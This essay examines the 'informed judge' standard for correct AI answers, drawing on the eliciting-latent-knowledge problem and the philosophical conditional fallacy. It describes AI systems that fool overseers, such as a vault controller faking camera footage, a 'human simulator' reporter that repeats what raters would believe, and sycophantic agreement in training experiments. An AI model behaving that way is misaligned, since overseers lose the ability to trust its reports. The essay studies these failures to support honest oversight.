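# Questions whose true answer changes when the person judging is informed or told

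## The informed human as the standard of a correct answer

A person who asks an AI system a question can often check the answer, but their own opinion is a poor test when the system has information they lack. One natural proposal for such cases, the *idealized-judge standard*, is that the correct answer is the one the person would give after learning everything relevant that the system knows. The standard distinguishes the *asker*, who is the actual person with their current beliefs and preferences, from the *informed judge*, who is the same person as they would be after learning what the AI knows and how it represents the world.

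The case for the standard comes from a simple question about a diamond. The standard works well for questions about where an object is or whether a machine works, but badly for questions whose true answer changes when someone learns the facts or hears the answer. For example, someone who asks whether they are confused about a subject, and then learns everything about it, is no longer confused. Similarly, a charity that publishes a forecast of its own fundraising may change how much it raises.

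### A diamond, a camera and two ways of answering

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and actuators, built to keep a diamond safe. The owner can watch a camera feed but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. At the core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People look at predicted videos and say which ones look good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of, and executes them.

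It is easier to produce footage of a safe diamond than to keep the diamond safe. The search may find actions that swap the stone for a fake, or that put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the resulting footage will look perfect. Yet the predictor must represent the trick in some way, because the trick is part of what causes the footage. For example, to forecast that the picture will rip next week, the predictor has to represent the picture. This is roughly what people mean when they say that the model "knows" the diamond is gone.

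Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but unsatisfying, because it leaves the owner in an arms race with their own security system. They would rather ask the model, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People can train the reporter on episodes simple enough that they are sure what happened, and hope that it still answers honestly in episodes they cannot follow.

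The hope may fail, because at least two different reporters would pass that training. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The *direct translator* goes through the points, finds the diamond, and reports which of the owner's categories it falls under. The *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude, and reports that. Christiano and colleagues describe the first answer as what the human "should believe" and the second as what the human "would believe".

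When people have labelled a training episode correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When people mislabel an episode, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher than the other reporter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator can score well in training without any such map.

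So "what the human says" cannot be the standard of a correct answer, and the same problem arises outside imaginary vaults. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a system's behaviour and training pushes the system towards whatever they rated highly. A rater who believes that the system has grasped a ball will reward it for grasping the ball, whether or not it did. The paper proposes modelling what the rater believed and treating the rating as a judgment of the believed behaviour. This reveals that the rater likes to see balls grasped, but it also amounts to conceding that the rating is no evidence of whether the system grasped the ball.

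The obvious response is to give people more information, and Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do so. They first let the person who operated the vault label the footage, since that person knows which trick they played. A reporter can match those labels by reasoning as the best-informed human would, checking for every software hole a human might think of, and still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. They then give people AI assistants who help them do science. But gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a model's parameters to reduce its errors, may pick up some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that has to explain things to people, so people would still know less than the model. Finally, they let people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case the people who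 adopted it cannot answer the question either.

Each of these methods improves the human's judgment but leaves them knowing less than the predictor. The idealized-judge standard takes these improvements to their limit, regardless of the resources required.

### The standard applied to the diamond

Christiano and colleagues never state the standard as a definition, but they come close in a passage where aliens give humanity the code of the simulation it lives in. People study the code until it becomes obvious to them how its parts match everyday objects. Nobody would have time to do this for a real model, but their point is that a team of humans with enough time could recognise the right translation, and that this might give "right translation" a meaning.

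Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) gives a more explicit version. It defines the answer to any question X as the probability that a human who reasoned perfectly would assign to X after conditioning on the predictor's full execution trace. The trace is the record of the predictor's entire computation and the data it saw.

Suppose that during the night a thief has replaced the diamond with a glass copy, and that in the morning the owner asks, "Is the diamond in the room?" The standard delivers its verdict like this:

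1. The asker watches the feed, sees something glitter on the pedestal, and would say yes. The human simulator therefore answers yes.
2. The predictor's internal state reflects the swap, because the swap affects what the camera will show, for instance how the copy catches the light.
3. The informed judge learns what that internal state stands for, and so learns about the swap.
4. The informed judge says no.
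5. The diamond is indeed gone, and it was just as gone before the judge learned anything.

The direct translator also answers no, so the right reporter meets the standard. If the diamond had been safe all along, the same steps would have led to the answer yes.

F(actual) is the fact as it stands in the asker's situation, and F(informed) is the same fact in the imagined situation where the judge has learned everything. Even a perfect judge reports F(informed), but the asker wanted F(actual). In the diamond case the two are equal, because what the owner learns later can't change whether the diamond moved during the night. The standard therefore needs both a competent judge and a fact that doesn't change as the judge learns.

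Demski's defence of his proposal concerns the humans' competence. He grants that the proposal looks "a bit absurd", since it amounts to having excellent humans examine the machine and work out what they can. But he argues that nothing could beat it. If a better way of extracting the model's knowledge existed, ideal human reasoners would find it and use it. If they would not endorse it even after thinking for as long as they liked, nobody could rationally trust it. This is a good argument for anyone who trusts human reasoning in the limit, and Demski admits that others will find little comfort in it. It does not address the requirement that the fact stay the same while the person learns. His formula can omit that requirement because conditioning a probability distribution on paper does not change the asker, whereas actually learning the information changes a person in ways that matter for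 some questions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses a much more modest version of the ideal judge. Each training example carries a label describing the flawed evaluator behind the feedback, and when the model is put into use, the label describes an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The reward favoured agreeing with the user to varying degrees, which the label stated. When the label described an evaluator immune to suggestion, the model approved 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, against 47.9 per cent for a model trained the same way without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not remove the habit of agreeing. In the other experiment, the training data was all politically slanted writing. Asking for "unbiased"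 output raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the original model's 82.0 per cent before any of this training.

These are small proofs of concept, as Harris and colleagues say. The ideal evaluator is also only a phrase in a prompt, and nobody has learned anything. But the addition task, like the vault, involves a fact that doesn't depend on who is checking, in this case the sum of three and four.

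### The same contrast in symbols

Earlier in 2021 Christiano had written the two ways of answering as a pair of formulas. The human's model of the world is W = (S, P, Ω, O). Here S is the set of possible histories as the human conceives of them, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O says what one would observe in each history. The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), with the same observations but its own histories and probabilities. A map c from S′ to S translates the AI's histories into the human's. Answer(q, p) is the ordinary-language answer to question q when p is a probability distribution over human histories. Then, for an observation ω:

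HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer, the human simulator, starts from the video and infers what happened using the human's beliefs. IntendedAnswer, the direct translator, infers what happened using the AI's beliefs, then uses c to translate the result into the human's terms. If someone has hacked the camera, c translates the AI's "hacked camera" into the human's "hacked camera", while HumanAnswer concludes from the video that "the diamond is there". Christiano worried that c might be very complicated. HumanAnswer doesn't need c, so a training process that favours simple solutions could produce HumanAnswer.

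The formulas also show that the direct translator and the informed judge are different standards, though they look like two descriptions of one ideal. IntendedAnswer reads its answer off a translated state of the world in which the asker is still ignorant, while the idealized-judge standard takes its answer from a person who is no longer ignorant. The two standards therefore give the same answer about the diamond but different answers about the asker's ignorance.

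### What Christiano, Cotra and Xu set aside

It would be unfair to blame the 2021 report for this, because its scope is deliberately narrow. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, they list informal criteria for a convincing counterexample, a case where a model clearly knew a better answer than it gave. Among other things, the question must be unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world, that thing must have effects people can observe and roughly understand, and the model's success in its original task must depend on it. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the events.

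They do discuss borderline cases: a chair that somebody replaces piece by piece, a disease that the humans attribute to miasma, and a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. In each case the doubt is about the concept, such as what counts as the same chair or a real strawberry. None is doubtful because learning the facts would change the facts.

Most of the questions that cause problems for the informed judge fall outside these limits. "Am I confused about this?" and "What do I want?" are about the asker's own mind. A mind is part of the real world and has observable effects, so one could object that these questions fall within the limits, but then the answer to the first depends on who understands the events. A bystander who understood everything could report that the asker is confused. If the asker is the one who comes to understand, as the idealized-judge standard requires, the confusion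 disappears along the way. Christiano and colleagues explicitly leave the hard questions about "what do we want?" to people's future selves, who will have had time to grow wiser.

"Will the appeal reach its target?" seems closer to the question about the diamond, because the money in a bank account exists outside anyone's mind. But if donors react to the forecast, there may be no single outcome to predict until somebody decides which forecast to publish. "What will I choose?" has both problems, because it concerns the asker's mind and the asker will hear the answer.

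Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to plain questions because they were looking for unambiguous failures and thought that answers to such questions might be enough for safety. If an AI reliably reports whether people are alive and unharmed, the philosophical questions can be settled later. They also recognized the danger of a judge whom the AI has altered. In an appendix, they insist on separating the person who evaluates a possible future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. Still, a standard's success on questions selected for being about diamonds is not evidence that it works on questions about the person asking.

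### An impossibility theorem for the easy questions

Even for questions inside the narrow scope, feedback on a model's answers cannot guarantee a direct translator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what causes what and whose nodes include an agent's decisions and rewards. In their set-up, a question is about a variable, and the agent answers with a value for it. An evaluator makes a best guess at the true value and rewards the agent for matching that guess. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable.

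Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in any training situation but would make some in a situation that training leaves out. Suppose also that the training procedure does not distinguish between agents that do as well as possible in training. The theorem is that this procedure may then produce an agent that reports the evaluator's guess, which is the human simulator under a more general name.

The proof compares a reward for giving the most probable true value with a reward for matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so both rewards favour the same answers. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore among the best performers in training, and a training procedure that is indifferent among the best performers may produce it. In the situation left out of training, the evaluator errs, and so does this agent. Friedl and colleagues give the example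 of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model may have learned to predict the engineer, and this becomes apparent only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

A companion theorem covers the case where the evaluator already makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them. Then, under some further conditions, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

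The main theorem is somewhat weaker than the title suggests. It concludes that the procedure *may* go wrong, and it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that looks inside the model or has some other way of preferring honest agents. Christiano and colleagues had already reached that conclusion in 2021. They spend much of their report looking for penalties on a reporter's complexity or computation that might make training favour the direct translator, and they describe how each penalty might fail.

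For questions about the asker, a background assumption matters more. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, that every variable has a unique name, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of them. They list this among their limitations, chiefly because an advanced AI might divide the world into different variables than its developers do. But "Am I confused?" can be ambiguous even when everyone uses the same variables. It might refer to the asker's state before the explanation or after it, and the theorem can't be applied until someone chooses between them. The companion theorem also requires that the agent's answer influence nothing except the agent's reward, which rules out a forecast that donors will read.

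### Two ways for the standard to fail

Away from the diamond, the idealized-judge standard can go wrong in two ways, and a cleverer judge is no help with either.

Informing the judge can change the fact being judged, so that F(informed) differs from F(actual). Defining the fact by the informed judge's verdict then commits what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. If the owner of the robbed vault asks, "Do I have a false belief about where the diamond is?", the true answer is yes, but the owner would answer no after being informed, because the false belief would be gone.

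Giving the answer can also change the fact, as with any forecast that its audience acts on. For example, the owner might ask, "Will the vault be unguarded tonight?" The model correctly predicts that nobody plans to be there and answers yes. The owner reads the answer and sends a guard, which makes the answer false.

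## The chameleon that changes color in the light: the conditional fallacy

A green chameleon sits in a dark room. It is so shy that it turns bright red as soon as anyone switches on the light. The philosopher Mark Johnston invented this example in the early 1990s as a problem for definitions of colour that refer to how things look. If a thing's colour is the colour it would appear to have in good light, then the chameleon is red even in the dark, when it is in fact green.

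Johnston also coined the name for definitions of this kind. A *response-dependent* definition defines a property by the response that suitable judges would have to it under suitable conditions:

x is F if and only if x would elicit response R from subjects S under conditions C.

For green, R is the experience of seeing something green, S is people with normal eyesight, and C is close observation in daylight. The encyclopedia article *Response-Dependence Theories* adds two requirements. First, one must be able to specify the conditions independently, so "whatever conditions lead people to the right answer" does not count. Second, the response must help explain why a thing has the property, so a thing is red because it normally looks red, and does not only look red because it is red.

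The idealized-judge standard does not share that last commitment, since nobody who proposes it thinks that the diamond is in the vault *because* an informed owner would say so. But it has the same form, with "the asker has learned what the AI knows" as its condition C. The chameleon is a problem for the "if and only if" itself, and so for anything with this form, regardless of which side is thought to explain the other.

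### How the definition fails

Taken line by line, the trouble looks like this:

1. The chameleon is in the dark, and it is green.
2. By definition, it is green if and only if it would look green to a normal observer in daylight.
3. If someone let in the daylight, the chameleon would turn red at once.
4. A normal observer who looks at a red animal in daylight sees red.
5. So the chameleon would not look green to a normal observer in daylight.
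6. So, by line 2, the chameleon is not green, which contradicts line 1.

The same reasoning with "red" in place of "green" leads to the conclusion that the chameleon in the dark is red. The observer, who has good light and normal eyesight, correctly reports the colour of the animal in front of them. But that colour is F(informed), and the definition treats it as F(actual).

Girard and Moretti (2014), in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, put the pattern into symbols. Write "q □→ r" for "if q were the case, r would be the case", which philosophers call a counterfactual. Then:

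Necessarily, p if and only if (q □→ r)
q □→ not-p
Therefore, not-p

Here p is "the chameleon is green", q is "a normal observer looks at it in daylight" and r is "it looks green". The second premise causes the problem, because it means that carrying out the test for p would make p false. The reverse pattern has q □→ p as its second premise and leads to the conclusion that p even when p is false.

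Robert Shope named this error the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno 2005) describes the danger as arising when someone analyses a fact by what would happen *if* something were so, and the "if" part is not always logically independent of the fact. One of its examples concerns a simple "defeasibility" theory of knowledge, on which a justified belief is knowledge as long as it has no defeater. A defeater is a truth that the person could not be justified in believing without the original belief losing its justification. Suppose a woman has never wondered whether the number of trees in the local park is even. She has no opinion about it, and she knows that she has none. Suppose the number is in fact even. If she were justified in believing that it was even, she would not be justified in thinking that she had no opinion. The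 fact about the trees is therefore a defeater, and on this theory she does not know that she has no opinion. If the number were odd, this particular objection would not arise.

### Wires that go live when touched

A similar problem arose independently in work on dispositions such as fragility and solubility. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* illustrates the "simple conditional analysis" with a wire, which is disposed at noon to conduct current when touched by a conductor if and only if it would conduct current were a conductor to touch it at noon. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Touching the wire produces a current, so the dead wire counts as live under the analysis. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead when something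 touches it, just as light changes the chameleon's color. Philosophers call dispositions that come or go in this way *finkish*.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis considered the objection that nothing in nature reacts instantaneously and that intuitions about magical devices prove little. He suggested replying with a case in which the object detects the stimulus in advance and loses the disposition before the stimulus arrives. A chameleon could do this without magic by changing color when it hears a hand on the light switch, before the light comes on.

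Lewis also proposed a repair. A disposition normally rests on some intrinsic property of the object, so on his analysis the object has the disposition if it would give the right response when it underwent the stimulus *and kept that property* for long enough. If the light were on and the chameleon's skin pigment stayed the same, the animal would look green. Other counterexamples remain. A glass packed so tightly that it cannot deform is still fragile, but it would not shatter if someone dropped it. Holding the glass's own properties fixed does not help here, because the packing prevents the glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

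Johnston's own solution was to refer to the disposition directly instead of spelling it out as a counterfactual. A thing is green if it is *disposed* to look green to normal observers in daylight. The chameleon in the dark has that disposition, although it would lose it when tested. This gives the right answer, but only to someone who can already tell which dispositions a thing has without relying on what would happen in the test. Simon Blackburn preferred an approach that Eline Busck Gundersen's survey of such defences, *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013), calls "elasticity".

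Lewis's repair depends on our being able to imagine running the test while the tested feature stays the same. We can do this with pigment and daylight because they are separate things, but we cannot do it when the test is itself a change to that feature.

### A question that its own test answers

Suppose a company has just trained a weather model. It forecasts storms well, but nobody has yet worked out what any of its internal representations stand for. If someone at the company asks, "Has any human learned this model's concepts?", the answer is no.

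The idealized-judge standard gives the other answer. The informed judge is a human who has, by definition, learned the model's concepts. If asked the question, they would have to say yes, and they would be right about their own situation. Under the standard, "yes" is therefore the correct answer for the actual asker too.

The same thing happens with "Does this model know anything that no human knows?" The informed judge has learned what the model knows, so they say no, although the model in fact knows a good deal that no human does. Both questions have practical uses, for instance when people are deciding how far to trust a system they do not understand. A model that answered by the standard would assure them that somebody understood the system, while the direct translator would tell them that nobody did.

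This is a purer case than the chameleon because it doesn't depend on temperament. A different chameleon would have stayed green, but a human who is informed of the model's concepts has, by definition, learned them. Lewis's repair fails because it would require the asker to learn the concepts while it remained true that no human had learned them. Johnston's also fails, because no actual state of affairs can be disposed to elicit a truthful "no" from a human who has learned the concepts and is describing their own situation.

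Someone could reword the question as "Has any human *other than the judge* learned this model's concepts?" That works if the judge learned them alone. If a team studied the model, the question has to exclude the whole team, and every new question needs its own exclusions. A more general remedy is to have the informed judge answer about the actual asker's world instead of the judge's own, as ideal-advisor theories do when they define what is good for a person. But this changes the standard, because the test is no longer what the judge would say if asked the original question.

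### The inquirer who has to exist

The best-known argument of this kind concerns truth itself. Some philosophers, called anti-realists about truth, hold that truth cannot outrun all possible evidence. On one version of the view, a statement is true if and only if an ideally rational inquirer would believe it in ideal circumstances. In 1982 Alvin Plantinga used his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association to argue that this view has a surprising consequence. Let Q be the statement that ideal circumstances for inquiry obtain, and let B(Q) mean that a suitably placed inquirer rationally believes Q. Simplified slightly, Brogaard and Salerno's reconstruction runs:

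1. According to the theory, necessarily, Q is true if and only if (Q □→ B(Q)).
2. Suppose that Q is true. By line 1, Q □→ B(Q). Since Q is true, so is B(Q).
3. So if Q, then B(Q). This follows from a necessary truth, so it is itself necessary.
4. Since Q never holds without B(Q), it is also the case that Q □→ B(Q).
5. By line 1, Q is true.
6. Everything used to reach line 5 was necessary, so Q is necessarily true.

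Ideal circumstances include an inquirer. If Q is necessary, such an inquirer must exist, but no human being exists necessarily. Plantinga welcomed this result. In the closing passage of his address, which the philosophy blogger exapologist (2009) reproduces, he agrees with anti-realists that truth is not independent of mind and recommends that they hold this view sensibly "by being theists".

Crispin Wright, and later Brogaard and Salerno, saw this as an instance of the conditional fallacy, not an argument for God. The theory makes "Conditions are ideal" true because people in ideal conditions would believe it. The weather model's concepts turned out to be known to humans for the same reason.

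Brogaard and Salerno found a gap in Plantinga's version of the proof. It assumes that a single set of circumstances is ideal for judging every statement, which few anti-realists would accept. A more plausible theory assigns each statement its own suitable circumstances. The circumstances suited to judging Q then need not be the ones Q describes, so the proof fails. This theory is also closer to the idealized-judge standard, on which the asker learns everything *relevant* to the question.

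They then found another statement that causes the same trouble: "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true." This statement is true whenever the conditions are ideal for judging it. By a variant of Plantinga's reasoning, it is therefore necessarily true, and since the ideal conditions include someone to do the judging, a universe without minds is impossible. This conclusion falls short of theism, but few people would expect a definition of truth to imply it. The example also suggests that limiting what the judge learns to relevant matters is not enough, because for some questions the relevant information itself changes the answer.

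### Two replies from logic

Anti-realists can reply that the proof relies on a controversial reading of counterfactuals ("if it were" statements), which they are free to reject. Moretti argued this in 2008 in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*. In a later paper, he and Girard go further and identify what the proofs assume about possibility.

Philosophers usually explain both "necessarily" and "if it were" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A statement is necessary in our world if it is true in every world that is possible relative to ours. "If q were the case, r would be" is true, roughly, if r holds in the worlds most like ours in which q holds. The first definition relies on relative possibility and the second on likeness, and the proofs assume a link between these two relations. Girard and Moretti call the link *relation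 containment*, which means that every world that matters for "if it were" statements about our world is also possible relative to ours. They prove that, given two weak background assumptions, a shorter argument of Wright's is valid if and only if relation containment holds. Plantinga's argument needs a stronger link because it concludes that conditions are necessarily ideal, while Wright's concludes only that they are ideal.

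Suppose the link is missing, and the most similar world in which inquiry is ideal is not possible relative to ours. The anti-realist's theory is a necessary truth, so it holds in every world possible relative to ours, but it may fail in the world where inquiry is ideal. Perhaps the inquirers there never form the belief that their conditions are ideal. Then the claim "if conditions were ideal, someone would believe that they were" is false. By the theory, conditions in our world are therefore not ideal, as everyone already thought.

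A world could matter to our reasoning even if it is impossible. One of Girard and Moretti's illustrations builds on Nathan Salmon's argument about a wooden table. The table could have come from a piece of the trunk one millimetre further along, but not from a piece a metre away, because then it would have been a different table. Yet "If this table had come from the piece a metre away, no pig would fly" seems true, and the same sentence ending in "some pig would fly" seems false. People appear to reason about the impossible origin much as they reason about possible ones. Girard and Moretti do not endorse the argument, and say only that anti-realists are entitled to use it.

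This is a serious reply on behalf of anti-realism about truth, but it does little for the idealized-judge standard. Girard and Moretti explicitly set aside the chameleon's pattern of argument. Their escape also requires the world containing the ideal judge to be impossible relative to ours, and it looks entirely possible for a human to learn a weather model's concepts. In a footnote, they discuss a related objection about statements whose test conditions could be met only in worlds possible relative to ours, and answer that they see no reason for an anti-realist to accept that such statements exist. The question about the weather model is at least close to being one. If some model's concepts were beyond any human, the escape might be available, but then there would be no informed judge to consult.

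Bonevac, Dever and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, also trace part of the problem to the logic. The argument in symbols depends on a rule that most logicians accept, that when q and r are both true, "if q were the case, r would be" is true as well. The rule follows from strong centering, the principle that no other world is as similar to a given world as that world is to itself. Bonevac and colleagues suggest that rules of this sort play a part in the counterexamples. On their view, finkish cases reveal presuppositions in how people reason with "if", and may call for a new kind of conditional that lacks some of them, but they don't provide a general way to refute analyses that use conditionals.

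So the pattern is very general, but whether it defeats a definition depends on which conditional the definition uses. A defender of the idealized-judge standard could try a different conditional, but would then have to explain what "the answer the informed judge *would* give" means. It could no longer mean the answer the judge gives in the most similar situation where they have been informed, and that simple meaning was most of the standard's appeal.

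### Wright's proviso and its price

Wright offered a different repair in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), and it needs no new logic. He moved the test conditions out of the definition and put them in front of it:

In the basic form, x is F if and only if (if conditions C held, x would elicit R). In the provisional form, if conditions C held, then (x would be F if and only if it elicited R).

The second form, a *provisional biconditional*, equates fact and verdict only where the test conditions hold. When the light is on, the chameleon is not green and does not look green, so the two sides agree. When the light is off, the definition implies nothing about the animal's colour, so the false conclusion about the dark does not follow. The two sides also agree on the question about the weather model. If the asker had learned the model's concepts, then some human would have learned them, and the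 asker would say so.

In elementary logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. If the definition's opening "if" is read that way, a definition whose conditions never hold would be true automatically, and every subject would qualify as response-dependent. Gundersen therefore reads Wright's proviso as a counterfactual, a substantial statement about what would be so if the conditions held. This matters a good deal for an idealized judge, because nobody expects the conditions ever to hold in full.

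For the same reason, the repair leaves out more cases here than it does for colours. Many things sit in daylight with people looking at them, so a provisional definition of green covers many cases. But no actual asker has learned everything relevant that an advanced AI knows, so a provisional version of the standard gives none of them an answer, even about the diamond.

To recover an answer about the diamond, we have to add the premise that informing the owner would not move it. Ordinary knowledge about diamonds establishes that premise. For the question about the model's concepts, the corresponding premise is false. In less obvious cases, somebody has to work out whether being informed would change the fact, and the provisional biconditional doesn't help with that. A developer who wants to train a model on the standard also needs a target answer for every training question. Where the standard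 gives none, they must drop the question or get the answer from somewhere else, which is still better than training on a wrong answer.

### A chameleon that minds being seen

Johnston's chameleon reacts to the light, but in Girard and Moretti's retelling it blushes when another creature spots it. Gundersen's objection to Wright in "The chameleon's revenge" (2011) depends on this difference.

A second imaginary chameleon stays green in full sun but turns red as soon as anyone judges it to be green. This time the judgment, rather than the test conditions, changes the color. The test conditions hold, so Wright can't reply that his provisional biconditional doesn't apply. It requires verdict and fact to match under these conditions, yet the verdict is "green" and the animal is not green. Gundersen considers two replies to the counterexample, finds both insufficient, and leaves the result as a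 challenge to anyone who relies on provisional definitions.

A self-affecting forecast has the same structure. When the vault's owner sends a guard on hearing that nobody will be there tonight, it is the model's answer that changes the plans, and not the information behind it. In both cases:

- the judge is competent and the conditions for judging are good;
- meeting those conditions leaves the fact alone;
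- the verdict, once given, makes itself false.

Separating the verdict from its effects would help with this problem. This is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle, a system rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. More information about the vault or the chameleon would not help, because ignorance does not cause the problem. Adding a condition about the judge's situation would not help either, because that situation was already as good as it could be.

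The forecast is in one respect the harder case. A defender of Wright can say that the observer was judging the animal as it was just before the judgment, when it really was green. This defense doesn't work for a forecast, because a forecast is about what happens after it is made.

If the second chameleon instead turned whatever colour people took it to be, every verdict would be correct and the provisional biconditional would hold. But the biconditional would be useless for finding out the animal's colour, since an observer who said "blue" would be as right as one who said "green".

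Gundersen concludes in her 2013 survey that response-dependence can be defended, and her defence makes the favourable conditions relative. She takes a similar line in the notes to her earlier paper, where she thinks daylight is not among the right conditions for judging the colour of unexposed photographic paper, because daylight would change it. Perhaps the right conditions for judging a shy chameleon's colour likewise involve a flash of light too brief for it to react to.

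On this idea, the best judge of whether any human has learned the weather model's concepts may be someone who has learned none of them and checks the company's records to see whether anyone has studied the model. That person gets the answer right when the fully informed asker gets it wrong, so being fully informed can't be what makes a judge suitable for every question. Someone has to choose the conditions for each question, and to choose well they must already know what would change the fact.

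## "Am I confused about this?": questions about the asker's own beliefs

Suppose a woman takes a tablet every day for joint pain and believes the drug is safe. An AI system has learned from the trial records that the drug slowly damages the kidneys. She might ask it "Is the drug safe?", "Do I believe it is safe?" or "Am I mistaken about it?" Each has a clear answer: the drug is not safe, she believes it is, and so she is mistaken.

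If an asker who wrongly believes that a drug is safe learned everything relevant that the system knows, she would say that the drug was not safe. She would also say that she did not believe it was safe and was not mistaken. These last two answers would be true of her once she was informed, but false of her when she asked. This is the same conditional fallacy as in the chameleon example, except that the change is in a person's beliefs rather than a chameleon's skin.

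| Question | The fact about the asker | Informed judge, speaking of their informed self | Advisor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the drug safe? | No | No | No |
| Do I believe it is safe? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Am I mistaken about it? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last column, the informed judge speaks about the actual asker instead of about herself. This is the *advisor reading* of the idealized-judge standard.

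Without it, the standard does more harm than giving two wrong answers. A judge who has learned everything relevant believes that the drug is safe exactly when it is safe, so "Do I believe it is safe?" becomes equivalent to "Is it safe?" (Tests of language models look for a similar confusion between what a user believes and what is true.) Such a judge is also never mistaken about the drug, so the "correct" answer to "Am I mistaken?" would be no for every drug and every asker, whatever the asker thinks. A system could give that answer without checking anything.

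The uninformed asker would also say she is not mistaken, because she cannot see her mistake. If a developer graded answers to that question by the informed judge's verdict, a human simulator would get full marks and the direct translator would lose marks for telling her the truth.

### Advising the person who asked

On the advisor reading, the judge learns what is in the trial records and reports that the woman who asked is mistaken. The judge no longer holds the false belief herself, but that doesn't affect the answer, because the question is about the woman's belief. In the earlier notation, the judge is in the informed situation and reports F(actual).

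Christiano and colleagues separate the evaluators of a possible future from its inhabitants in much the same way. The evaluators would learn about that future by asking the AI what it predicts would happen there. They foresee a complication because the evaluators may have different preferences from anyone in that future. Such a difference matters less for a question about belief, since whether the woman thinks the drug is safe does not depend on what the judge would like.

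The judge has to know what the asker believed. She used to be the asker, but learning can disturb people's memories of what they used to think, and even an accurate memory may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example. A professor announces a surprise test for either Wednesday or Friday, and adds that if it happens on Wednesday, a drug will then erase the students' memory of it. A student who had no test on Wednesday correctly remembers having none, but she does not know that she had none, because she would seem to remember the same thing if there had been one. A judge who suspects that learning has rewritten her memories is in the same position, even if her memories are accurate.

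Relying on what the AI knows about the asker is safer, but this requires evidence about the woman as well as the drug. "Am I mistaken about it?" does not reveal what she thinks, and she may be asking because she has already begun to have doubts. If the AI cannot tell what she believes, the best it can do is answer conditionally: "If you think it is safe, you are mistaken."

The word "I" must also keep referring to the asker. If the judge receives the original sentence, she will naturally take "I" to mean herself and truthfully answer no. Someone has to reword the question first, for instance to "Was the woman who asked at noon on Tuesday mistaken about the drug?" The same goes for "now" and "yet", and for "any human" in the question about whether any human has learned the weather model's concepts. The unique names that Friedl and colleagues assume for their variables would fix these references,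 but anyone using the advisor reading has to supply those names.

When the judge speaks about the asker from outside, it hardly matters that the two are versions of the same person. A doctor who knew the trial data and what the woman thought would give the same answer. Being a version of her still helps the judge determine what she means by her words, such as how much risk she would accept in a drug she called "safe". Otherwise, the advisor reading of a question about belief is very close to what the direct translator was already doing.

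### Why she cannot simply accept the answer

The advisor's answer is true, but telling the woman can make it false. Suppose the system writes, "You falsely believe that the drug is safe." If she trusts it and accepts that the drug is harmful, the sentence stops being true. If she then continues to believe the sentence as written, in the present tense, she has replaced her false belief about the drug with a false belief that she is wrong about it.

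In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the sentence "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence isn't contradictory, and it could be true of someone who forgot going, but it would be absurd for anyone to assert it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it isn't absurd for someone else to say the same thing about Moore, or for Moore to say it about his own past. The woman's version is "The drug is harmful, but I believe that it is safe," which she would have to believe to accept the system's answer without changing its tense.

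Roy Sorensen's book *Blindspots* (1988) gave such truths their name. A *blindspot* is a consistent proposition toward which a particular person cannot have a particular attitude, such as rational belief, at a particular time. A claim that someone is making a specific mistake is a blindspot for that person. The woman's doctor could conclude from the trial records that she is currently wrong about the drug. She could not reach the same conclusion from them, because once she accepted that the drug is harmful, she would no longer be wrong. Even a perfectly rational person would have this blindspot.

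Ignorance and error work slightly differently here. Let *u* stand for "the drug is harmful", and let B(*u*) mean that the woman believes it:

Ignorance: *u* and not-B(*u*)
Error: *u* and B(not-*u*)

For ignorance, the argument is short:

1. Suppose she believes "*u* and not-B(*u*)".
2. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes both parts of it, so B(*u*).
3. The second part, not-B(*u*), is therefore false, and so is the whole.

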